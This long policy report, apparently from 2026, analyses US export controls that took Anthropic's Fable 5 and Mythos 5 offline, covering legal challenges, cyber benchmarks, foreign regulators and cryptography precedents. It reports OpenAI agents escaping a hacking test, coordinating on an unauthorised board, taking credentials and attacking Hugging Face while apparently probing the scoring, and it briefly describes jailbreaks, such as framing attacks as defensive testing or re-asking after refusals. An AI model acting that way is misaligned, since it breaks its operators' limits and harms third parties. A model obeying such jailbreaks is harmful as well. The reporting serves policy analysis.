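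If using a model is protected speech, a licence requirement is a prior restraint, a rule that makes speakers get official permission first. Mark and Scher list four safeguards such a scheme needs: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Lutnick's letter had none of these, or almost none. It set no standard for approval and no deadline, applicants faced a presumption of denial, and Congress had removed the usual form of review.

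The government's best response is that it was restricting what the model can do, not what anyone wants to say. Courts have often upheld limits on software for that reason, although the early encryption cases gave programmers some protection. If a rule does not depend on the content of speech, the safeguards on Mark and Scher's list are unnecessary. The government then has to show that it has an important interest and that the rule reasonably fits it. It could easily show the interest, and it could add that Anthropic's older models stayed online. The fit would be harder to show, because the letter restricted translations and poems along with attack code.

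A court might instead decide that the restriction was based on content, since officials feared particular answers about software flaws. The government would then have to show a compelling interest and a much closer fit between that interest and the restriction. Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to use international law and settle disputes peacefully. The government did not have to prove that either of the two groups in the case was about to attack the United States. The ruling helps the government show a compelling interest, but it is weaker support for a close fit, because the ban covered named organisations and the Anthropic letter covered every foreigner.

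An American user or a foreigner living in the United States would have a credible First Amendment claim against a broad ban on access, but winning would not be easy. A narrow control on hacking-related answers would be much easier for the government to defend.

### Reasons and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking a person's property without due process, which usually means notice and a fair chance to respond. The plaintiff must first show a legitimate entitlement to what it lost. Anthropic could point to its contracts and to a product already lawfully on sale. Government lawyers would answer that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners, a principle the Supreme Court stated in 1933.

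The most useful precedent for Anthropic would be *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). President Barack Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a naval training site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and to respond before the president decided. Officials gave Anthropic only verbal evidence and a 90-minute deadline, and the letter that followed contained little explanation.

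The government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards if the danger is urgent. Mark and Scher cite a 1908 case in which the Supreme Court let Chicago seize spoiled food from a cold-storage company without a prior hearing, and they expect courts to give the government at least as much leeway with a dangerous AI model. Anthropic also got meetings at the Commerce Department three days after the letter. A court might therefore excuse the lack of a prior hearing on 12 June, but it might be less forgiving if the department had kept the models offline for months without giving reasons.

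Customers have a weaker claim. In *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980), the government decided to stop paying for care at a nursing home, and the residents demanded a hearing because they would have to move. The Court held that they had no right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home and harmed them only indirectly. Legion's position was similar.

Anthropic might also have claimed that it was treated worse than its competitors. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), the Supreme Court accepted such a claim from a single homeowner, whose village demanded a 33-foot strip of her land for a water connection but only 15 feet from her neighbours. Anthropic had some basis for a comparison, because its tests suggested that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities. But the government needs only a rational reason for the difference, and it had one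 because the unrestricted Mythos model lay behind Fable 5's safeguards. Mark and Scher consider such claims highly unlikely to succeed.

### Why a company might rather negotiate

Legion might have gained very little even if it had won. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally may not issue injunctions broader than the plaintiff needs. Judges can still set aside some agency decisions for everyone under the APA, but section 4821 makes that remedy doubtful for export controls. A judge might only have ordered the Commerce Department not to penalise Anthropic for serving Legion. Anthropic was not a party, so it would then have had to decide whether to turn a model back on for one customer.

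Anthropic would have been the stronger plaintiff, and it was already suing over the supply-chain designation. Instead of challenging the restriction, it said on the day Legion sued that it was "grateful to the administration" for working to resolve the matter. Its other lawsuits help explain why it didn't sue. In California, it won an injunction within 17 days of suing, but most of its claims went undecided until late August. The D.C. Circuit ruled against it. Egan (2026), in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published on the legal website Just Security three days after the letter, describes the controls as "unprecedented". No earlier ruling had settled whether such a control was lawful, so the outcome was hard to predict.

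Anthropic got the controls lifted in 18 days through talks. A lawsuit would have been faster only if the court had moved exceptionally quickly. It would also have required Anthropic to accuse the officials whose cooperation it needed to bring the models back and release later ones. Even if Anthropic had won, the Commerce Department could have written a narrower letter with better reasons, and a loss would have given the government a precedent to use against every developer.

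A settlement can also include terms that a court is poorly placed to write, such as conditions for restoring access. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments in the United States, Europe and Asia and found that only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully explained when it may start again. A judge could have declared the June letter unlawful, but it would have been well outside a judge's usual work to decide which institutions should get Mythos 5 first and what Anthropic had to fix before the public got Fable 5.

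## How much capability the restrictions control in practice

Whether restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5 made anyone safer depends on what attackers could use instead, how soon other developers would catch up, and what defenders would do with the extra time. A judge's ruling on whether Lutnick had the power to restrict the models would not have settled that question. Researchers have measured the rival models in some detail, but there is much less evidence on how defenders use a delay.

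### The security experts' letter

On Sunday 14 June, two days after the shutdown, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published an open letter asking Lutnick and Cairncross to lift the controls. More than 40 people had signed by that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). SC Media later counted 126 signatories, including at least 21 chief executives and 26 current or former heads of security. Axios put the total at nearly 150 on 16 June. The signatories included Moussouris, Joe Levy of the security company Sophos, and Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer.

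The signatories considered Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting software flaws. They argued that the jailbreak had only let users check code for security problems. Users could get similar help from GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's own Opus and Sonnet models, or from Kimi 2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. They added that the published Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, and that the Chinese government probably also had unpublished ones.

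Two critics quoted by SC Media thought the signatories' arguments were inconsistent. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, accused some of them of playing down hacking abilities they had earlier described as a threat. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security startup, said their statements "contradict each other". He has a point, because if other models are just as good, defenders who lost Fable 5 could switch to one as easily as attackers could, and the shutdown did little harm.

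The signatories' best answer is that a bank's security team needs approval and a contract before it can use a new tool, while a criminal can use any tool without them. But both models had been out for only three days, so few teams could have come to depend on them.

### What the tests found

The evidence supports the signatories' position on finding flaws much more than their position on exploiting them. An exploit is code that turns a flaw into a working attack, and writing one is usually harder than spotting the flaw.

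The most useful comparison is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome. The model gets a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and builds the most powerful attack it can. The score is the share of 16 possible results the model achieves, from causing a crash to running code of the attacker's choice. Another test, CTF-Archive, consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

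| Test (score in per cent) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |

GPT-5.5, which was already on public sale, did about as well as Mythos Preview on the puzzles but clearly worse at building exploits. GLM-5.2 was far behind on both. CAISI tested the three American models with their outer safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers use them with the safeguards on. In a separate set of ten exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.2 never refused. The difference may therefore be smaller than the table shows for an attacker choosing between a weaker model that always helps and a stronger one that often declines.

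Two security companies found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai claims that its next model, GLM-5.3, slightly beats Mythos 5 at finding known flaws, by 84.5 per cent to 83.8. On ExploitBench, it reports only 54.4 per cent for GLM-5.3 against 78.0 for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A developer's own scores deserve some suspicion, but Z.ai had no reason to understate its model's ExploitBench score.

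British and American officials tested Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July, and it failed to run its own code through any of the 41 flaws. The best closed models succeeded on about 20, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Stamos himself accepted a limit of this kind, telling Axios that only the Mythos models could build fully autonomous chains of attack.

Withdrawing Fable 5 did little to restrict access to the flaw-finding described in Amazon's report, because other models could do it. The withdrawal would have removed a scarce capability if the jailbreak had unlocked Mythos's full ability to build exploits, but no public evidence shows that it did.

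### How much time a restriction can buy

If open-weight models match a closed model's abilities a few months later, restricting the closed model can delay access to those abilities by a few months at most. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated this lag in May 2026 from an index that combines many benchmarks. CAISI (2026) estimated it that same month for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Two later studies covered only hacking: *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), and an October analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

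| Source | Date | What it measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap had narrowed. But it warned that this did not show whether open models would match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch's October figure suggests that they had not fully matched it.

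Four to seven months after Fable 5's launch falls between early October 2026 and early January 2027. The controls lasted 18 days, between a twelfth and a seventh of the four to seven months. They probably did not change the date, since Chinese developers kept working. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, four days after Lutnick's letter. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with Opus 4.6.

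Distillation could change this calculation, since a developer that copies American models needs access to their answers. One of the companies that tested GLM-5.2 suspected that Z.ai had distilled it from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment. According to Tech Policy Press, the unconfirmed reports of Chinese access to Mythos also mentioned a fear of distillation. But GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both stayed online throughout the shutdown.

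### What defenders can do with the time

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows the value of early access. A single release of the browser fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. In Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), his colleagues credit both the model and their own improved methods for steering models and filtering out false reports.

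Most software has no such team. By late May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws in 281 open-source projects, and the maintainers had patched 97 of them, or about 6 per cent. Some of those reports were recent, but Krikorian concludes that the shortage is of people who can sort and repair flaws. A volunteer with a hundred unread reports needs help with those more than access to a model that would write more.

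Patches also create a danger, because they show attackers where the flaws were. Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox patches to Mythos Preview, which built working exploits from eight of them. The model also took full control of Windows in eight of 21 attempts, without the source code. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes into one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users could have received the updates. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so restrictions on American models no longer protect users who are waiting for an update.

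Time therefore helps defenders most when they have the best model and attackers do not. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview in April came close to that. Under the June letter, the defenders who had Mythos 5 lost access to it, though Korman pointed out that most defenders never had it.

Stamos worries about longer-term harm. He told Axios that officials had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". A developer that took that precedent seriously might train its next model to refuse such work, which would hurt defenders more than an 18-day shutdown.

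### The best case for a short delay

On 12 June officials could not yet tell how broadly Amazon's technique worked. If it was narrow, a pause would leave customers without a new product for a few weeks. If it was general, anyone with an account would have a rare ability to attack for as long as the model stayed online, and nobody can undo a break-in. Suppose the damage in the second case were fifty times the harm done by a pause. Pausing would then make sense if the chance that the technique was general exceeded 2 per cent, even though a pause near that threshold would usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

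People with no reason to defend Lutnick also think short periods matter. In August more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, warned that "we have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses", according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Z.ai withheld the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested the safeguards and gave selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Krikorian, who called the June shutdown reckless, accepts that export controls can provide "friction and time, which is worth something".

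The case for a pause weakens as testers learn more, and after a few days of talks the bad scenario should have looked much less likely. The delay gave Anthropic time to build its new classifier, but there is no public evidence that hospitals or water utilities used it to repair anything.

Attackers could have done a lot without a frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that AI-run attacks so far have relied on familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, so a warning with a deadline for fixing them might have helped a small utility more than any restriction on Claude.

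### Published weights

Nobody can recall published weights, and their safeguards offer little protection. AISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but got past the refusals by asking again. An order like Lutnick's could stop an American company from publishing further versions, but it could not affect copies already on servers abroad.

This permanence also helps defenders, because nobody can switch off their copy of a model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during an attack in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

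### Customers without passports

Inspectors can check the serial number on a restricted machine and visit the building where it is supposed to be. R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that they have no comparable checks for an online model. Besides the citizenship problem Anthropic faced in June, a commercial VPN can hide a customer's location, and an American can lawfully ask the model a question and forward the answer to a friend abroad.

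Identity checks would help somewhat, though R Street notes that the law requiring banks to carry them out does not apply to AI companies. But a determined spy can borrow an identity, so a ban on foreign users mainly stops people who don't hide that they are foreign. Woodward and Rogoyski recount a campaign against about thirty organisations that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators got Claude to carry out an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work by presenting it as defensive testing.

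### The attack on Hugging Face

Rules about release and foreign access do not cover models that a company runs on its own computers, such as the OpenAI models that broke out of a hacking test in July 2026. These models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's live systems.

The nonprofit METR, which measures what AI agents can do, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked.

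METR's findings only partly support Woodward and Rogoyski's view that the models did what OpenAI told them to do. OpenAI had not asked the agents to set up a message board or investigate the scoring.

Neither Executive Order 14409 nor Lutnick's letter applied, and even a strict licensing system for releases would not have covered the attack, because OpenAI had released nothing. A rule on internal use could require developers to isolate such tests properly and report break-outs quickly. The September accord covers part of this, but only as a promise.

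### Who knows what a model can do

CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without anyone's help, but it needed Anthropic to supply a version of Mythos Preview without the outer safeguards. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that officials keep consulting companies that know the most advanced models. Officials have little choice, but a company that supplies the evidence for a restriction may also have a commercial interest in it.

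CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, points out that Amazon, which warned about Fable 5, both invests in Anthropic and competes with it. Officials had only a day to check Amazon's findings before Lutnick sent his letter. The outcome may also discourage future warnings, because companies now know that reporting a jailbreak may lead the government to shut down a partner's product.

Sometimes even the developer doesn't know what its models are doing. The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI realised only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If an official had asked the company on 15 July whether its tests were under control, it would probably have said yes in good faith and been wrong.

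### Whether improvised controls help China

Some critics think sudden restrictions damage the American lead they are meant to protect. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop the spread of frontier AI through export controls and would do better to regulate it at home. An analyst quoted in Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) says American companies can adapt to a narrow directive, but a sweeping one "risks pushing innovation offshore while China advances". CEPA adds that European and Asian customers are looking for less erratic suppliers, and that no country can suddenly ban a model customers have already downloaded.

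The mechanism is plausible, but the size of its effect is unknown. Companies rarely replace a supplier in under three weeks, and a customer that downloads a free Chinese model may pay its developer nothing. CAISI reports that Z.ai's market value rose about tenfold between January and July, to $65 billion, on 2025 revenue of only $105 million. Investors expect Z.ai to grow, but no evidence links the rise to the American shutdown.

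Supporters of restrictions worry more about China stealing models than about it winning customers. Shortly before the June order, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, urged officials to consider how to protect model weights from theft by China. Anyone who stole a copy of Mythos 5 would have, within a day, capabilities that open-weight developers need months to match. This is a strong reason to guard the weights but a much weaker one to ban every foreign user, since ordinary customers never receive the weights.

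Swift (2026), in *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, reports that Kessler defended the controls on other grounds, as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. Published standards would address much of the critics' objection, because a hospital in Leeds could then judge how likely it was to lose its supplier. But the administration has kept even its testing framework secret.

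## What governments outside the United States do under existing powers

Most governments have no frontier developer in their country, so they cannot block the rest of the world's access to a model as Lutnick did. They can ask foreign developers for early access to models, or use their own laws to restrict a service on their territory.

| Government | Instrument | What officials can do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
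| United Kingdom | Voluntary agreements | Ask to test models before release | Tests of most Western frontier models, with a gap in September 2026 |
| Italy | Data protection orders | Stop a company processing the data of people in Italy | ChatGPT returned after four weeks; no known settlement with DeepSeek |
| South Korea | Recommendation under privacy law | Investigate, fine and order corrections | DeepSeek downloads resumed after ten weeks |
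| China | Filing and security assessment | Keep an unapproved service from the public | Hundreds of approved services |
| European Union | AI Act | Demand documents, test models, withdraw them and impose fines | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |

### How Britain tests models without a statute

Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to test frontier models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Parliament has never given the institute powers of its own, and AI minister Kanishka Narayan called its work "voluntary collaboration" in a written answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). By October 2025 the institute had tested more than 30 models.

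*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times profile published in The Indian Express, describes how four AISI testers asked a chatbot for the ingredients needed to make anthrax. When it declined, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them full instructions. In another test, AISI staff needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI reports such failures to the developer, which tries to fix them and tells AISI what it changed.

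AISI can ask developers for much more access than a customer gets. Whittaker reports in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American institutes deep access to their systems in 2025. Anthropic said it had supplied models without safeguards, prototypes of new safeguards, and the scores its classifiers gave to individual requests. Testers can use these to see which part of the defence failed and why.

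Developers get skilled testing in return. AISI has roughly 100 staff, some from intelligence agencies, and the government has committed £360 million to it. But AISI cannot set a release date or make a company fix the problems the institute finds.

### What happens if a developer refuses

A developer that refuses to let AISI test a model before it goes on sale breaks no law. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI relies on developers' goodwill. AISI can still test the model once it is on sale, but by then attackers may also have access to it.

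The public might not learn of a refusal. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether four American developers had given AISI the same early access that Google gave it for Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government does not give "a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

AISI's access also depends on the US government. In April it was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. In September it did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic said only US organisations had.

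Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes an unnamed American official as saying this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, which would fit such a policy only if American officials had tested it first.

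On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes him as saying this followed weeks of talks with the US government and the developers. He did not name the other models, so it is unclear whether AISI has received Mythos 5.1. He also warned that a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

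Pressure for a statute has grown in Britain. Narayan said in August that the country would consider regulation if voluntary testing no longer protected the public, according to CNA's *Britain says it is open to AI regulation*. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten gaps in British safeguards. The committee wants AISI to supply technical evidence and a separate regulator to have the power to delay or prohibit deployment, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Separating these roles makes sense because a developer may show less to a tester who can punish it.

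Ministers may already be seeking some of this power. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that the government added to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October, which Smith reads as allowing officials to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that Narayan had described the planned amendments more modestly, as a way to report and review serious incidents. At the end of November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

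### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used a general privacy law against ChatGPT. Article 58 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets a national authority limit or ban a company's processing of personal data. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a fault exposed some users' chat titles and payment details, the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no clear legal basis for training on it, and did not check whether users were children.

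OpenAI could not run ChatGPT in Italy without processing such data, so it blocked access from the country. Blocking by location was enough because the order, unlike Lutnick's letter, did not depend on users' citizenship.

In April the Garante published a list of conditions, and ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. By then OpenAI had explained its use of data more clearly and given Europeans, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a form to object to training on their data. OpenAI also let people ask for the deletion of false information about them and asked Italian users to confirm their age. None of the conditions required OpenAI to make the model less capable. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company contested the fine.

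On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante used its GDPR powers to order DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

DeepSeek's app had disappeared from Italian app stores the day before, but many people could still reach the website. No settlement with the Garante is publicly known. Italy's competition authority closed a separate case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings about false answers.

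### South Korea's suspension of downloads

On 15 February 2025, DeepSeek accepted a recommendation from South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission to suspend new downloads of its app. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. The commission had found that the app sent data to a company affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and that DeepSeek's privacy policy fell short of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. DeepSeek admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law.

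Downloads resumed on 28 April. By then DeepSeek had stopped sending users' prompts to the ByteDance affiliate, published a Korean privacy policy, and let users opt out of having their prompts used for training. The commission also told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already transferred.

The suspension was nominally voluntary, but the commission could have opened a formal case and imposed fines. Unlike the White House, the commission published its findings and told DeepSeek what to change. Neither the Korean nor the Italian measure affected DeepSeek's published weights, which anyone in either country could still download and run without sending data to China.

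### Approval before launch in China

China comes closest to licensing. Under interim measures in force since 15 August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other agencies issued the measures under existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information.

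Despite its name, a "filing" requires the CAC's approval. The company first tests its own model and sends the results, along with its training-data rules and lists of blocked words, to the CAC's provincial office. Officials there also test the model and pass the application to the national CAC, which decides whether to register it. An app that only uses another company's registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

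A technical standard from 2024 sets the pass marks. Reviewers check answers to at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it ought to answer. Many of the prohibited answers concern politics, such as calls to overthrow the state. The tests have little to do with a model's ability to break into networks, which is the only danger the American benchmark measures.

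By the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346 services. The measures do not cover models that a company uses only for its own research, so they would not have prevented an accident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face.

Chinese officials can order a provider to suspend a service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. In 2024 a district office in Chongqing found that an AI writing website had produced prohibited content, and made it switch off text generation for 15 days. By June 2025, a campaign by the Cyberspace Administration of China against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 apps, mini-programs and other AI products. Its targets included unregistered services and tools that make fake nude pictures.

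### The European Union's statutory powers

The AI Act gives the European Commission powers written for general-purpose models. Its duties for developers took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

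The Commission can demand documents from a developer and, if these do not show whether the developer complies, can demand access to the model and test it. It can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must hear the developer before imposing a fine, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, protections that Anthropic did not have on 12 June.

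The EU AI Act does not require companies to get approval before releasing a model. It also cannot force an American company to supply Europe with a model that the US government wants to keep in the United States.

### How allies reacted to the June shutdown

Many European politicians treated the loss of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as proof of dependence on foreign technology. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warned that a country that relies on others for its technology could be disconnected overnight, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. Al Carns, a former British defence minister, said that British hospitals had been piloting the model, though any such pilot was only days old.

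European politicians disagreed about how to respond to the deactivation of Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Bruno Retailleau wants public contracts to favour European suppliers, and Jordan Bardella wants more support for the French developer Mistral, according to Journal du Net's *L'Europe s'inquiète après la désactivation de Mythos 5 et Fable 5*. The same article reports that Jean-Luc Mélenchon's party calls for UN negotiations. France's advisory council on AI urged Europe to control its infrastructure and keep its talent, according to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5* (2026). Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed Britain's high energy costs and its preference for safety over opportunity.

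There is more evidence that governments are alarmed than that they have acted. In October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) also promises money for chip design and says the investment will reduce dependence on other countries. But the largest programmes predate the shutdown. Britain launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in April 2026, and the EU announced its plan to mobilise €200 billion in 2025.

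### What smaller states can afford

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that states with little AI capability cannot realistically train frontier models. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power for such models, and a single training run may cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Even Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws only about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much.

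They recommend cheaper forms of independence and give rough costs.

| Option | Rough cost | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Run open-weight or licensed models on domestic computers | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Sudden loss of a foreign model |
| Control national data and audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Adapt open-weight models to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by global companies |
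| Train specialists and test models independently | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use the technology |

For critical services, Woodward and Rogoyski also advise using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producer countries, with an open-weight model in reserve. They say governments should store the weights themselves and regularly practise switching over. The only producer countries are the United States and China, so a Western defence ministry could hardly use suppliers from different countries.

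The open-weight reserve is more practical. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3. At an assumed price of $40,000 each, they would cost about $2.6 million before power, staff and spare capacity, which most governments could afford. But the best chips are under American export controls, so a state that buys them still depends on Washington for more. It is still better off, because Washington cannot easily switch off the chips it already has.

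A model behind the frontier would be enough for much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code. For work that needs a more capable model, Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. They admit that such promises may not be fully credible. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, because the United States, though an ally, could deny it GPS in a crisis.

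They also consider the objection that June 2026 was an aberration, since access returned within weeks. They answer that governments tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. The White House's September request to keep new models from AISI supports this answer, although officials made a request that time rather than issuing an export order.

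## Earlier cases in cryptography and virus research

Governments used voluntary review and export licences before frontier models existed. From the late 1970s, American officials used both to slow the spread of cryptography, the science of secret codes. In 2012 the Dutch government demanded an export licence for a scientific paper on bird flu. Most of what officials tried to restrict became public anyway.

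### The National Security Agency's review of cryptography papers

Until the 1970s, few people in the United States outside the NSA worked on advanced cryptography. In 1976 the Stanford researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea behind public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate privately without first exchanging a secret key. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt codes it could not break, or would notice that their existing codes were weak.

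The first attempts to stop cryptography research failed. In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineering society IEEE that papers at an upcoming conference might violate arms-export law. The agency said he had acted on his own. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) recounts that Stanford's lawyer thought Hellman could legally present the work, but warned him that the university could not go to jail for him. Hellman presented two students' papers on their behalf, and the government took no action.

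In 1978 the Patent Office put a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. Officials withdrew the order about two months later, after protests from the university and in the press. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded in a nonbinding internal memo that the arms-export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained private researchers from disclosing cryptographic ideas (Pierce, 1984, *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*).

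Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a law to restrict cryptography research but found no support in Congress. He then proposed talks with the universities and warned that he would seek legislation if the talks failed. The American Council on Education set up a nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which included the NSA's general counsel. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy was necessary.

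In 1981 the group recommended a trial of voluntary review. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes, deletions or delays it wanted. An author who disagreed could ask for a review by five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Nobody would have to submit a paper or follow the advice. Davida, the only member to dissent, feared that a voluntary system would be a first step towards a compulsory one.

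### What the review held back, and why it faded

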